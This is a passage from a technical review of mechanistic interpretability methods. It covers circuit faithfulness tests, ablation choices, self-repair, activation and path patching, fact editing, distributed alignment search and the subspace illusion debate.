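- **Minimality.** For every head in the circuit, there should be some set K such that removing the head makes a difference once K is gone.

Completeness and minimality both deal with redundancy. Suppose a model has two identical circuits in parallel, joined by an OR gate. Either circuit alone is faithful. But if a researcher has found only one and removes it from both C and M, nothing is left of C while M still works, so C is incomplete. If the researcher has found both, each looks unnecessary until the other is removed, which is why the minimality test removes K first.

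The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, so it retained 87% of the performance. It also seemed complete when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole classes of them. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some whose removal left the circuit and the model differing by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes and had no clear interpretation. Every head passed the minimality test, but the threshold was only 1% of the original logit difference.

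Judging circuits by faithfulness alone would have led to a worse explanation. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model. But removing a whole class of heads hurt this circuit much more than it hurt the model, which showed that the circuit was missing components.

### Comparing circuits with random ones

There is no obvious pass mark for a score like 87%, so Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* and applied them to six circuits. Two were programs compiled into small transformers, so the true circuit was known. The other four came from trained models: the indirect object circuit, a circuit in GPT-2 small for choosing a later year, and two circuits in tiny models, one for continuing a repeated sequence (induction) and one for completing Python documentation (docstring).

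The researchers removed connections between components instead of whole components. Their three strictest tests were:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit should outperform the full model about as often as the model outperforms the circuit.
- **Independence.** After removal of the circuit, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the intact model.
- **Minimality.** Each connection in the circuit should matter more than one from a random path added to it.

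| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no significant difference or dependence. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss a difference or dependence that exists.

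The circuits did better against random ones. The published indirect object and later-year circuits were both significantly more faithful than random circuits 90% of the size of the whole model. Yet Shi and colleagues could delete about 20% of the connections in the indirect object circuit and half of those in the later-year circuit without making either less faithful.

Removing the indirect object or later-year circuit did more damage than removing the entire model when the replacement values came from a run on an altered prompt, but not when they were zeros. Shi and colleagues suspect that artefacts of the data caused this. It may also have happened because replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts, whereas replacing everything leaves activations that are consistent with one another.

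### What the readout receives

In a very different network, *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) later also found a circuit that was better than random but not sufficient. Dhawan studied 50 trained versions of flyvis, a model of the fruit fly's visual system. Its 64 cell types are connected according to a wiring map of the real brain, and its task is to estimate motion. Dhawan kept only the cell types in the known motion pathways and examined the eight subtypes of motion-detecting cell, called T4 and T5. The pathways passed if at least six subtypes kept roughly their original preferred direction and at least half of their selectivity for it. They passed in only 4 of the 50 versions, although they outperformed all 20 random sets of the same size in 35 versions.

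A search found better sets in 25 versions, and these sets differed between versions. A circuit found in one trained model may therefore be absent from other models with the same design.

Dhawan measured the T4 and T5 cells directly because the model's output was hard to interpret after ablation. A trained decoder produces this output by estimating motion from the activity of 34 cell types. Dhawan tested ten versions of the model that kept only the photoreceptors and up to 20 other cell types, and none matched the intact model's output on more than four of eight test clips. But ablation also silences many of the decoder's inputs, so the decoder could fail even if the remaining cells still computed motion correctly.

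Removing only the named part can cause the same problem. Silencing T4 and T5 left 40 of the 50 versions with at most two of the eight clips correct. But these cells supply 8 of the decoder's 34 inputs, so the result doesn't show whether the rest of the network needs them or only the decoder does.

The replacement values can also supply the answer that the circuit is supposed to compute. When Dhawan replaced the removed connections with their average current on the same clip, a median of 4.5 connections seemed to be enough in 16 of 20 cases. But in 13 of those 16, the remaining connections contained no path from the photoreceptors to the decoder, so they could not have been passing on what the model saw. The averages differed between clips and so revealed the answer. When Dhawan used zeros instead, no search over up to 60 connections succeeded in any of the ten versions. For the main experiments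 on single connections, Dhawan used averages from other clips.

### One circuit, many scores

The published score of 87% for the indirect object circuit is also specific to one method. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with different choices:

- Removing connections instead of whole heads gave substantially higher scores. When they also respected the circuit's token positions, which matches the original hypothesis most closely, the median was well over 100%.
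- Resampling gave lower scores than averages, although the difference was significant only when they removed whole heads.
- Ignoring token positions, so that each head in the circuit stayed on or off throughout the sentence, lowered the scores.
- Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gave higher scores than dividing one average by the other.

The circuit also scored higher on sentences that mention the repeated name first. Scores for individual sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. These extremes are weak evidence about the circuit, since they can occur whenever the full model's logit difference is near zero. But even the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit and the model differ on many sentences despite the average score of 87%.

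The choice of ablation can change which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a small transformer compiled to calculate what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Like component A's steady contribution of 10, this information survives resampling but not zero ablation. Earlier researchers had included the connection in the true circuit, and three automatic methods for finding circuits, all of which used or approximated resampling, had failed to recover that circuit exactly. Miller and colleagues found that all three could perfectly recover the circuit that is correct under resampling.

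They recommend choosing the ablation to suit the question. Zero ablation is appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes GPT-2 small predict a name at all, and mean ablation if the question is only how it picks between the names.

### Self-repair

Removing the name movers can make them look almost unnecessary, because backup heads compensate for the loss. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They suggested that this compensation comes from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so could train it to work when parts are missing.

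But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a language model with 7 billion parameters trained without dropout. In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later one contribute more to the right answer. They compared two measures of a layer's importance on factual prompts: how much its output directly raises the top answer's score, and how much that score falls when the layer is removed. Removing a layer should lower the score by at least the layer's direct contribution, since removal can also disrupt later layers, but for most prompts and layers the score fell by less.

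*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the difference between these two measures. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right answer's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

Removing a head can lower a score by less than the head contributed, even if no backup takes over. Suppose one head adds 1.0 to a score and a later head responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first head also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) found that the two negative name mover heads account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are removed.

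Some self-repair is a side effect of the ablation. Before calculating the final scores, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so this step enlarges everything that remains, including the other contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, although they consider the figure rough. Setting one head in the last layer of a small model to zero sometimes raised the right answer's score, even though no later component could have compensated.

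They found self-repair in several families of models on ordinary text, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. They are therefore less worried about its effect on circuit searches, which only need to decide whether a component belongs. A few components matter far more than the rest and still stand out when their measured effect shrinks. Borderline components are more likely to be misclassified.

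### Reducing the errors

Different remedies address different errors. Resampling and mean ablation usually keep activations closer to their normal range than zero ablation does, and researchers can also hold the final rescaling fixed during the ablation. Resampling can still insert contradictory information, which causal scrubbing is meant to avoid by swapping only activations that are interchangeable under the hypothesis. Optimal ablation reduces spoofing, but it doesn't prevent backup heads from taking over. It may make this more likely, since the constant that does the least damage could be one that lets the backup heads work well.

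Researchers can deal with backup heads directly by removing them together with the heads they replace, as in the completeness and minimality tests. But they first have to find the backups, and a head may be identifiable as a backup only after the main heads are gone. Trying every combination isn't feasible, since even 26 heads have about 67 million subsets.

Researchers can also use the explanation to predict a mistake by the intact model. If GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the right name as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% normally. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra text alone didn't cause the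 errors. Ablation artefacts can't explain this result, but it supports only the general claim that the model detects repetition. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

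## Copying whole activations between runs

Ablating a component removes everything its output contains. When GPT-2 processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations encode that the text is English, that it is about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Activation patching lets researchers change one of these and keep the rest. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest copying activations from "The Louvre is in" to find where the model handles the landmark, or from "Il Colosseo è dentro" to find where it represents the language.

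### One pair of prompts

Zhang and Nanda (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The intact prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which should be completed with "Paris", and the broken prompt is "The Colosseum is in", which should be completed with "Rome". Both prompts need the same number of tokens so that each activation in one run has a counterpart in the other.

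1. Run the model on the intact prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the broken prompt and record the scores of "Paris" and "Rome".
3. Run the broken prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one, such as an MLP's output at the last token of the landmark's name. The later layers then compute as usual.

The recovered fraction measures how far the patch moves the logit difference ("Paris" minus "Rome") from its value in the second run towards its value in the first. Repeating the third step for every component and token shows where patching has an effect.

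A high value means that the activation contains something that distinguishes the Eiffel Tower from the Colosseum and that later layers can use. This could be the landmark's name, its city, its country or all three, because the copy includes everything at that place. A high value also doesn't show that the model looks up the city there. For example, copying the whole residual stream at the last token after the final layer would always restore "Paris", because the model has already computed its answer by then.

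As with the repeated names in the indirect object task, patching can't reveal anything the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

### Restoring and breaking

Researchers can copy in either direction. Copying an intact activation into the broken run (denoising) tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a broken activation into the intact run (noising) tests whether the intact activation it replaces is necessary for the behaviour. As with the logic gates earlier, restoring one component at a time finds both inputs of an OR gate and neither input of an AND gate, while breaking one at a time does the reverse.

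Restoring can also succeed with much less than the whole circuit. In Heimersheim and Nanda's hypothetical "Nobel Peace" circuit, restoring the final neuron alone brings back "Prize", because that neuron's saved output already reflects both words. Breaking identifies the two words, the head that feeds the neuron, and the neuron itself. A set of components that passes the restoring test may therefore be only a cross-section of the circuit, through which all the relevant information passes.

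Many automatic searches discard each component that seems not to matter before testing the next, so the result can depend on the order of testing. Suppose A and B feed an OR gate, and the search tests components by breaking them. If it breaks A first, the behaviour survives because B is still intact, so the search leaves A broken. Breaking B then makes the behaviour disappear, so the search keeps only B. Had it started with B, it would have kept only A.

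*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* proposes searching for connections in both directions, breaking and restoring, and comparing the results. Connections found only by breaking belong to AND gates, those found only by restoring belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. As expected from these labels, removing one connection from an AND gate in GPT-2 small did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one from an OR gate did little. In the indirect object circuit, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same role, and the AND gates usually joined heads with different roles.

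Removing a circuit found by searching in both directions damaged the model more than removing one of the same size found by breaking alone, so the combined search had missed less. But the combined circuits were no better at performing the task on their own. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return about the same number of connections. If one returns more, some ADDER connections end up in the wrong group.

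### Path patching

Copying a head's output changes the input of every later component that reads it. Path patching limits the change to one path, from a sender to a receiver. Wang and colleagues used it to trace the indirect object circuit. They first ran the model on the original sentence with the sender's output taken from an altered sentence, and recorded the receiver's resulting activation. During this run they held the other heads at their original outputs but let the MLPs recompute, so the path could still run through MLPs. They then ran the original sentence again and replaced only the receiver's activation with the recorded one. The change in the logit difference measures that path's importance.

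Path patching can distinguish two arrangements of components A and B that look the same in ordinary patching. A may affect the output only through B, or A may affect it directly while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the effect. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops the method into a general way to state and test claims about which parts of a model a behaviour depends on.

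### Choosing the broken prompt and the measure

The map also depends on how researchers break the prompt. Zhang and Nanda compared two methods, replacing the key tokens, as in the Colosseum example, and adding random Gaussian noise to their vectors. In GPT-2 XL, they restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time at the last token of the subject, such as the landmark's name. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak hardly stood out with replacement. When they varied the number of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement.

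They suspect that noise puts the model off-distribution. In the indirect object task, the name mover heads normally give 0.58 of their attention to the right name. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" reverses the names' roles, and the heads attend to the new right answer as usual. When noise is added to the same token instead, they split their attention between the two names, with 0.26 on one and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads closed the whole gap in the run with the replaced name (a recovered fraction of 1.04) but only 0.49 of it in the noisy run. The same heads look half as important when the noise has disrupted something else that the name movers need.

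The results also depend on which tokens are corrupted. Zhang and Nanda detected at most one of the three name movers when they corrupted the second "John", but they found all three with almost every version of the method when they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead.

Measuring probability can also miss components. After the second "John" becomes "Mary", the probability of the original answer is only 0.03, so no patch can lower it by more than 0.03. Patching negative name mover 11.10 lowered it by 0.022, too little to count as a detection. Measuring the logit difference instead detected both negative heads. Probabilities also exaggerate effects near a threshold. If the other scores stay the same, adding 2 to a token's score raises its probability from 27% to 73%, but from 0.2% to only 1.5%.

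One influential claim about factual recall is that it takes place mainly at the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda added up the patching effects at that token across all layers in GPT-2 XL and divided by the total at the middle tokens of the subject:

| How they broke the prompt | Ratio using probability | Ratio using logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Token replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

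The last token dominates in the first result but comes second in the last one, even though both used the same model and type of question. Zhang and Nanda recommend using token replacement and the logit difference where possible.

They also advise patching single layers first. When they restored three, five or ten MLP layers together, with noise as the corruption and probability as the metric, the peak effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the layers' separate effects, respectively. A peak from a group of layers is therefore evidence about the group, and the layer at its centre may do little alone.

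### Finding a fact and editing it

If patching finds where a model stores a fact, that should be a good place to change the fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this with 652 facts that GPT-J knows. They located each fact by causal tracing, which here means corrupting the prompt with noise and restoring MLP activations. They then used ROME, which rewrites part of one MLP's weights, at different layers to make the model give a false answer.

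The layers that tracing picked out were no easier to edit than other layers. At layer 6, where ROME normally makes its edits, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

These figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left few failures for tracing to predict. But the result also held for other editing methods and kinds of edit, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these experiments, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

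Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing are different problems, though they still consider tracing informative about how models recall facts. Tracing shows which activations carry the information when the model recalls a fact. Editing requires a place where a change can override that information. Since each layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit at one layer may override what several others contribute.

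Tracing may be more useful for finding the right token than the right layer. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Tracing pointed to early and middle MLPs at the last token of the subject, and edits worked best in the same general region. But the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those found by tracing, so Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by trying the edits.

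Tracing can also give different layers for the same fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed the Eiffel Tower's connection to Paris at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. These are only a few examples, but this variation is a problem for a method that has to choose one layer.

A single layer may work for nearly all facts. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited facts at every layer of three models. On a set of biographical facts in GPT-2 XL, edits scored 0.89 when each fact had its own best layer, 0.83 with the best single layer, and 0.69 when causal tracing was used to choose the layer. On most other datasets, the best single layer scored above 0.95. They chose the single layer using the test facts, but layers chosen on separate data also worked well.

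In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) partly defend localisation. They agree that tracing effects on the output is a poor guide to where to edit, and found that edits based on it often did no better than retraining the whole model. They argue that tracing favours the components that turn a stored fact into an answer, so editing those components leaves the fact in place.

They looked instead for the layers where the model retrieves the fact. For questions about an athlete's sport, these were the layers where a probe's accuracy rose rapidly. They trained only the MLPs in those layers so that the model would give a different sport, then retrained the edited model on the true sports of half the athletes. The model recovered about 20% of the true sports of the other half, compared with up to 63% after edits based on causal tracing. The edits at the retrieval layers also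 carried over much better to multiple-choice questions.

The relearning result comes from only one of their tasks, because in the others the facts were too easy or too hard to relearn regardless of where the edit was made. Still, Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether an edit produced the new answer. Measuring how thoroughly the edit replaced the old fact can favour different locations.

Conversely, a successful edit at some location is also weak evidence that the edited behavior is localized there. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used probes to pick 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B that seemed to represent truthfulness. Adding a simple truthfulness direction to these heads made the model's answers more truthful, and the same edit worked much less well on random heads. This looked like good evidence that the probes had found the right heads.

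But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads often did as well as the chosen ones, and editing either set worked nearly as well as training the whole model. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, though none of the five had high probe accuracy. An edit trained to produce a behaviour can evidently do so at many locations in the model. A constructive test is less prone to this problem if researchers compute the vector from the hypothesis and fit it to activations, rather than adjusting it until the output is right.

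### What patching one place at a time misses

Researchers also use patching results to predict what happens elsewhere in a circuit. If patching a head raises the logit difference by 0.5, they may assume that patching it would have the same effect after a change to an earlier head. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) shows that patching one place at a time generally can't test this assumption.

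Suppose component A outputs a, and a later component B reads it and normally outputs b = 2a. On the original prompt, a is 0, so b is 0. One hypothesis is that the model's score equals b, and a rival is that the score equals b + a(b − 2a). The table shows the score each hypothesis predicts.

| Intervention | a | b | Score = b | Score = b + a(b − 2a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
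| Set A to 1 and let B respond | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Set B to 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Set A to 1 and B to 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 8 |

When we patch only B, a stays at 0, so the extra term is zero. When we patch only A, b becomes 2a, so the term is again zero. This holds for any values we insert, so no number of single patches can distinguish the hypotheses. When we patch both, setting A to 1 and B to 5, the term is 1 × (5 − 2) = 3.

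Patching one component at a time can miss more complex terms in the same way. For two components, a cubic formula, in which each term multiplies at most three factors of a and b, has 10 independent terms. Single patches can determine at most 7 independent combinations of them. The remaining three correspond to a(b − 2a), a²(b − 2a) and ab(b − 2a). Single patches therefore miss 30.0% of the dimensions of this class of hypotheses. With five components, they miss 40 of 56, or 71.4%.

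These percentages apply when connections are affine, meaning that each component's output is a constant plus fixed multiples of the outputs it reads, as with b = 2a. In the idealised cases that Kadu and colleagues analysed, only terms of degree five or higher can go undetected when there is a normalisation step between two components, and none can when there is a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. Real transformers combine all of these operations.

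In GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, patching single attention layers could always give some evidence of any cubic term, but the evidence was often weak. Kadu and colleagues worked out from each connection which term would be hard to detect, like a(b − 2a) in the example. In 171 of 185 runs, this term was more than ten times as visible, measured by mean square, when they patched both places together. In 180 runs, the advantage was larger than for 95% of randomly chosen terms. These figures measure how easily an experiment could detect such an interaction if it existed, not whether the models contain one.

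Kadu and colleagues look for one by measuring B's effect twice, once with A unchanged and once with A patched. In the example, suppose we change b from 0 to 5. Under the first hypothesis, this adds 5 to the score whatever a is. Under the second, it adds 5 when a is 0 and 10 when a is 1, where the score goes from −2 to 8. The second measurement requires holding B at its original output while A changes, which ordinary patching doesn't do.

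Kadu and colleagues applied this test to the indirect object circuit, with an S-inhibition head as A and a name mover as B. In the median run, changing the S-inhibition head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, as a root mean square over the tested combinations. The largest change for any single combination in a run had a median of 17.4%. A replication on 24 new prompts stayed within both preset size limits for all eight sentence templates. They still call the result exploratory because the planned comparison with heads outside the circuit was inconclusive, as most of the changes for those heads were too close to rounding error.

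The small change gives some support to adding up these heads' contributions, but the test leaves out the S-inhibition heads' main role, which is to redirect the name movers' attention. Kadu and colleagues fixed the name movers' output themselves, so we can't use their result to predict what a name mover would output after an S-inhibition head changes.

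## Copying only the part that the hypothesis names

When researchers patch the S-inhibition heads, they copy both the name signal and the position signal. To test a hypothesis about position alone, they need to copy only the position signal from the donor run and leave the rest of the recipient's activation unchanged. The hypothesis also has to predict what the model will output after this change.

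### Swapping one variable of an algorithm

In an interchange intervention, the prediction comes from an explicit algorithm. Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it adds the first two and then the third. On the input 1, 3, 5, this algorithm computes 4 and then 9, and on 4, 5, 6, it computes 9 and then 15. If we replace the 4 in the first calculation with the 9 from the second, the algorithm outputs 9 + 5 = 14.

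We then make the same swap in the network. If we think that a group of neurons holds the sum of the first two numbers, we copy its activation from the run on 4, 5, 6 into the run on 1, 3, 5, and check whether the network outputs 14. Neither input gives 14 on its own, so this test is stricter than checking whether the output moves towards the output for 4, 5, 6. If the neurons already held the final answer, the network would output 15.

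If the network and the algorithm agree after every possible swap, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Agreement is rarely perfect, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the same output as the algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a study of whether such explanations are unique, defines perfect alignment as an accuracy of 1 for every variable.

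Even a perfect score doesn't prove that the neurons store the sum, because the swap would still give 14 if they stored the 4 and the 5 separately.

### Distributed alignment search

A variable need not have neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs "true" only if both are 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

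h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. Suppose the recipient's input is (0, 1), the donor's is (1, 1), and we want to replace only the recipient's x₁ with the donor's. The algorithm predicts "true", since x₁ and x₂ are then both 1. But copying h₁ from the donor gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "false". If we first undo the rotation, the two coordinates are x₁ and x₂. Swapping the first and rotating back gives 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, so the network outputs "true".

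Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation from examples:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many rotated coordinates to assign to each variable.
2. For many pairs of inputs, calculate the algorithm's output after a swap.
3. Rotate both activations, copy the variable's coordinates from the donor to the recipient, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to make the algorithm's output more probable, leaving the network's own weights unchanged.

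A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many coordinates a variable needs. The coordinates that belong to no variable keep the recipient's values. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes these coordinates as a subspace for activity irrelevant to the behaviour.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and outputs true if the objects match in both pairs or differ in both pairs. For example, (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are true, but (A, B, C, C) is false. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. In the first layer, DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00 for this algorithm, while a search through groups of whole neurons reached 0.60. Guessing gives about 0.50. For a rival algorithm that stores the identity of the first object, DAS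 stayed close to 0.50. These scores come from the data used to learn the rotation, but the low score for the rival shows that DAS couldn't fit every algorithm.

They then used a second rotation to test whether the subspace representing "the first pair matches" also encodes the identity of the first object. The result was no better than chance, so the network seems to store the comparison itself. The result was different in BERT, a language model trained here to decide whether one sentence follows from another. DAS found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car", but the subspace could be split into the identities of the two words with an accuracy of 0.97 to 0.98. BERT was storing the words, and later layers could work out the relation from them.

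Geiger and colleagues also applied DAS to untrained networks with random weights. It couldn't raise the accuracy above chance in small networks, but it could in networks with far more neurons than inputs, because the search had more random structure to use. Language model activations have many dimensions, which is a reason to run the same search on an untrained copy as a control.

### The subspace illusion

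DAS looks for any direction that produces the predicted output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that it can find one that the network doesn't use. To patch along a single direction v of length 1, they compute

patched activation = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

where h is the recipient's activation and h′ is the donor's.

Their simplest example is a network that outputs its input x unchanged. It computes three hidden values, x, 0 and x, and outputs twice the middle one plus the last one:

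- The disconnected value is x, but it has no effect on the output.
- The idle value would affect the output, but it is always 0.
- The working value is x, and the network copies it to the output.

Suppose the recipient's input is 1 and the donor's is 5.

| What we patch | Disconnected | Idle | Working | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Disconnected value | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
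| Idle value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagonal between disconnected and idle | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Working value | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The donor's disconnected value is 4 higher, and its idle value is the same. Patching along their diagonal splits this difference, raising each value by 2. The rise in the disconnected value has no effect on the output, but the rise in the idle value adds 4 to it. The patch therefore looks as successful as one on the working value, even though it leaves that value unchanged and activates a path that the network never uses.

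Makelov and colleagues expected to find such directions in MLPs. In GPT-2 small, the second matrix of each MLP maps the values of 3,072 neurons to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations are disconnected. They chose the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers in the indirect object circuit but contributes little to the task. They used DAS to find one direction for the order of the two names in this MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

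They then patched between sentences that differ only in the order of the names. This patching should make the model prefer the repeated name. The table shows how far the logit difference fell, as a share of its original value. At 100% the model no longer favours either name on average, and above 100% it favours the wrong one. The connected part is what remains of a direction after removing everything that later components can't read. For the residual stream, Makelov and colleagues counted only what the name movers read to compute where to attend.

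| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream, connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

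The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP does nothing useful. The residual stream direction's effect hardly depends on its disconnected part. This direction has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used different names, objects and templates from the training sentences. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect doesn't depend on the learned weights. They argue that a direction like this probably exists in every unused MLP between two components communicating through the residual stream.

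The illusion may also explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing found little sign of them. An edit can create a path to the new answer in a layer that never stored the old one. Makelov and colleagues approximated ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL with changes along a single direction of the MLP's activation, and in layers 20 to 35 the two kinds of edit were very similar. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, the edits almost completely stopped working.

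### A dispute over the word "illusion"

Alternatively, the MLP may represent the order of the names in two directions whose effects normally cancel. Patching only one of them would disrupt the cancellation, while patching the whole MLP would preserve it. Makelov and colleagues accept that their results are compatible with this but consider it unlikely, because such an exact cancellation would have to occur in a great many MLPs, including ones with random weights.

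In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label "illusion". They show that the test for an illusion can flag even the working value in the three-value network. The output depends only on twice the idle value plus the working value, so the working value's direction also has a disconnected part. Removing that part cuts the patch's effect to a fifth, so the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

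This figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues' formula uses directions of length 1, and after rescaling to that length, the patch gives the full 5. The same is true of the diagonal, because a single output number can depend on only one direction, so the example is too small for the test to separate the two. The test is more informative for an MLP in GPT-2 small, which has 768 output dimensions.

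Wu and colleagues' broader point doesn't depend on this calculation. Different inputs move an activation along certain directions, and those directions don't have to be orthogonal to the disconnected ones. A genuine representation will therefore usually have a disconnected part, so the presence of one isn't by itself a sign of an illusion. A researcher needs further evidence, such as the effect of patching the whole component.

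They also object to measuring the effect by the fall in the logit difference, which can be large without any change in behaviour. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves, but the model still gives the same answer. In their own experiments, the MLP direction flipped 4% of answers and the residual stream direction about 70%. They take the 4% to mean that DAS found nothing relevant in the MLP.

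That example starts from a model that is almost undecided. GPT-2 small is usually more decided, and a 46.7% fall in its logit difference reduces the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference to accuracy because several components may share a job, and none of them can flip the answer alone. In Wu and colleagues' results, for example, head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, would look irrelevant if judged only by accuracy. Its accuracy was 0% on its own and less than 20% together with head 8.10, but the combined attention output of layer 8 reached about 48%.

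For factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. These directions often changed the answer, so accuracy alone would not have revealed a problem with them. Wu and colleagues reply that with only one pair, DAS learns to return the donor's answer, which is an uninteresting hypothesis. They recommend training on many examples and testing on others. Makelov and colleagues recommend working in the residual stream, where no signal can bypass the patch at that token, and checking a direction's role by other means.

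### Maps that fit any algorithm

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map, the function that rearranges the activation, to be a rotation, and the network might store a variable in a form that no rotation can isolate. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined what happens if the alignment map can be any reversible function.

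They prove that a perfect map then exists between any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, under a few further conditions. Different inputs must lead to different activations at every layer, and every possible output must have some activation at each layer that produces it. The inputs must be countable, as all finite texts are, and the network must have enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.

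These conditions allow the map, rather than the network, to carry out the algorithm. If every input has its own activation, the map can identify the input and place any variable we like in the chosen coordinates. After a swap, the coordinates usually form a combination that no input produces, and the map can assign this combination to whatever activation makes the network give the predicted output. Such a map works like a lookup table, so a perfect score is not evidence of how the network computes.

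The proof shows only that such maps exist, but Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for the indirect object task. One variable in the algorithm records the order of the names. Using a flexible map built from a small reversible network, they aligned the algorithm with randomly weighted models with 100% accuracy. They also aligned it, less accurately, with the trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which never learned the task.

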